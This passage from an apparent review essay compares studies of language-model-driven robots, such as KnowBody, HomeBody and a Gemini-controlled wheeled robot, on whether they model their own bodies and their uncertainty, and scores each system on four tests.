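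Siyao and colleagues attribute this to how developers train vision-language models, which teaches them to describe images rather than sense their own movements. But they also acknowledge that their interface gave the models only a camera view from the body and a written history, with no joint angles and no signal when a leg hit a table. These missing inputs could also explain the result, since a person with numb legs and a narrow field of view would bump into furniture too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same models with joint and contact readings.

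The software around the model made a large difference. In a test of 100 episodes with Gemma 4, the humanoid reached the object 27 percent of the time when a second prompt checked each proposed skill before the body moved, and 2 percent of the time without the check. These scores also come from models older than GPT-6, which newer robots use.

### A chatbot on wheels

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, asked whether a model could work out what kind of body it had. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot and sent it camera images, distances to obstacles, and readings of position, speed and acceleration. The prompts avoided robotics terms. In each round, Gemini guessed what it was, its size, how it moved and where it was. Its earlier guesses became part of the next prompt.

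Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit". Over three and a half minutes of driving, it came to describe itself as a mobile indoor robot. It was much worse at estimating its size.

| Dimension | Actual | Gemini's average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 541 mm | 240 mm | 55.6% |
| Height | 225.5 mm | 340 mm | 50.7% |
| Width | 581 mm | 340 mm | 41.4% |

Another language model scored the guesses from 0 to 5. The size estimates averaged 3.14 because the scoring rules rewarded plausible answers as well as accurate ones. The estimates would suit some small robot, but a larger robot that relied on them would try to drive through gaps much too narrow for it. Like the chatbots that described AI agents in general, Gemini may have been describing a typical robot.

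When the researchers removed the memory of earlier guesses, the scores jumped between 0 and 5 from one round to the next. Without the camera, the average self-identification score fell from 3.27 to 1.66, and Gemini often described itself as a hovering inspection drone. Removing any one of the other sensors made little difference. The researchers note that they tested only one robot.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues see this as a step toward a minimal self. It is at least evidence that a language model can combine sensor readings with general knowledge to infer what kind of machine it is in. But a separate mapping program chose the robot's movements, so Gemini couldn't test a movement to reduce uncertainty about the robot's size. The study also doesn't report that Gemini estimated how far off its guesses might be.

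### A body model outside the language model

In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an explicit body model to consult. Their system, KnowBody, connects GPT-6 to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper without changing GPT-6's weights. The body model starts from the hardware description, separate measurements and a recording of one unrelated task, in which the arm put bread in a basket. It covers how arm movements shift the camera image, where the fingertips are, and which paths the joints can follow.

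Suppose GPT-6 has to write with a marker. The robot accepts commands for the position of its gripper, but the ink comes from the tip. If p is the gripper's position, R its orientation and r the offset from the gripper to the tip, the tip is at

x = p + Rr

GPT-6 chooses where the tip should go, and the software uses the formula to work out where the gripper has to be.

Each answer from the body model comes with a status and, where available, an error estimate. The status is "supported" if the recordings cover the question, "unknown" if they don't, and "invalid" if the request is faulty. For example, if the arm has never moved in a certain direction, the software returns "unknown" instead of predicting how such a movement would change the image. An occupancy field, by contrast, always returns a value.

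If the marker leaves no line, the tip may not have touched the paper, or the marker may have slipped in the gripper or dried out. KnowBody separately checks whether the arm made the requested movement, whether the camera image changed as the body model predicts, and whether the task succeeded. GPT-6 can then request the observation that would distinguish the remaining explanations. A lasting change to the body model must pass a test on new data and takes effect only in a later episode.

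Correcting the body model can also change how the software should interpret old data. Suppose the software has recorded that an object didn't move when a fingertip stopped 3 centimeters above it. If it later finds that the finger is 1 centimeter longer than it had assumed, it corrects the gap to 2 centimeters and stops using any rule based on the old figure until it has retested that rule.

Across four tasks, GPT-6 succeeded in 12 of 16 trials with KnowBody and 4 of 16 with an ordinary agent program. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 80 such experiments. But the two programs also differed in memory and in how they checked for success, so the result doesn't show how much the body model helped. The experiments also don't show how accurate the error estimates were.

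Lou and colleagues didn't damage the arm, but they could test TRACKING by bending a finger a known amount and checking whether the software withdrew its "supported" status before GPT-6 relied on the old shape.

GPT-6 by itself still lacks a self-model, since the estimates are in separate software that it can consult but not edit. But this doesn't show that GPT-6 and the software together lack one. Baltazar's uncertainty about its joints was also in one part of its software, and that is no reason to deny that the robot as a whole had it.

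### Robots that stop when unsure

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) used GPT Astra to run a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it hadn't seen before. The robot explored the room, and Astra built a simulated copy of it from the recordings. Astra then completed tasks by calling ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. In one demonstration, the robot remembered which drawer held a person's medicine, fetched it and threw away a spoiled carton.

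This is much more than the models in HumanCLAW achieved, but HomeBody gives the language model less to do. The navigation skill plans the route, and other skills correct some of their own errors. Astra receives the result of each skill and can change its plan if one fails. The lasting model that Huh and colleagues describe mainly represents the kitchen, so it would help Astra find a drawer but not discover that the robot's wrist was loose.

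Other robots, which use vision-language-action models (vision-language models trained further to output movements), do estimate their own uncertainty. In Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a robot stops when it isn't sure what to do and waits for a person to help. The researchers then train it on those cases, which reduces the training it needs by up to 20 percent. This closes the loop that Kulveit and colleagues described, because what happens during use changes the model, although a person has to step in. The robot's uncertainty is about the task and the situation. An unfamiliar object and a worn joint might both make it stop, and the university's account doesn't describe a way to tell them apart.

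*SCALE* (2026) uses uncertainty about the next action to adjust how a robot looks at its surroundings and how it moves. The paper connects this idea to active inference. In one example, the robot's most probable movement would have hit a bowl, but high uncertainty made it consider other movements, and it reached over the bowl.

The robot in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) asks for help when its action seems uncertain. Its average success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than when it asked equally often at random times. A component trained to estimate uncertainty from the internal representations of the robot's model also worked better than the spread of the model's action probabilities. The model therefore contained useful information about its reliability that its output probabilities didn't fully capture.

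### The four tests

| System | SUBJECT | TRACKING | USE | STAKES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots asked about themselves | No. Their answers fit AI agents in general about as well. | No. Open-weight models confused altered activations with unusual prompts. | Untested. The researchers recorded the predictions but didn't let the models act on them. | No. The predictions are about answers and behavior. |
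| Gemini on a wheeled robot | No. It guessed its size without an estimate of its error. | No. There was no uncertainty estimate to rise. | No. A separate program chose the movements. | No. It guessed its type and size, not its condition. |
| GPT-6 with KnowBody | Yes, by design. It checks the arm's response separately from the result of the task. | Untested. Contradictions can suspend an estimate, but nobody damaged the arm. | Yes. An "unknown" answer can lead to a new observation. | No. Its body model covers geometry and movement. |
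| Astra with HomeBody | No. Its memory mainly describes the room. | No. A failed skill changes the plan, not a confidence in the body. | No. It reacts to failures, not to an uncertainty estimate. | No. Its tasks don't involve keeping itself running. |
| The Munich robot | No. Its doubt is about the task. | Untested. The account describes no change to its body. | Yes. It stops, and the researchers retrain it on those cases. | No. It judges whether it can do the task. |

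KnowBody does at least as well as the older robots on SUBJECT and USE, and it may pass TRACKING. The claim that language models lack embodied self-precision is correct for a chatbot that has never controlled anything, but too strong for a robot that combines a language model with a body model.

### Architecture, training and deployment

Much of what language models seem to lack depends on how people deploy them. Gemini's description of itself became incoherent without its stored guesses, which were kept by the software around the model. The models in HumanCLAW had no sense of touch because nobody gave them touch input. GPT-6 had the same weights in all 16 trials with KnowBody, whether it succeeded or failed, and in the trials without it. Keeping the weights fixed is also a choice, as the Munich robot shows.

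Training probably explains why models describe themselves in such general terms. They learn from text by and about many people and AI systems, which contains little about any particular model and even less about any particular body. A model may learn from this text how long markers usually are, but it has to look or move to determine how far the marker in its gripper sticks out.

A model's uncertainty estimate depends partly on its architecture. If a model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50 percent each, both directions may be fine, or one may be wrong and the model lacks the information to identify it. A robot should pick either direction in the first case and gather information in the second, but the probabilities are the same in both. An ensemble or a separately trained estimator can help distinguish the two cases, but either has to be added to the standard design.

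Kadambi and colleagues see a deeper architectural gap in that standard language models don't maintain and monitor an internal state over time as a brain does. Stored text and outside software can do part of this. They could also supply a battery level or motor temperature with an error bar, which would be enough for the functional version of STAKES. No such addition would satisfy Seth, whose objection applies equally to robots without a language model.

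A language model's architecture doesn't prevent it from using the forearm calculation. An engineer could provide the calculation as a tool that returns the forearm's estimated length and standard deviation, and the model could decide to turn the arm around before lifting anything. Researchers would still have to check that the model does this when the standard deviation is large, not only when prompted to be careful.
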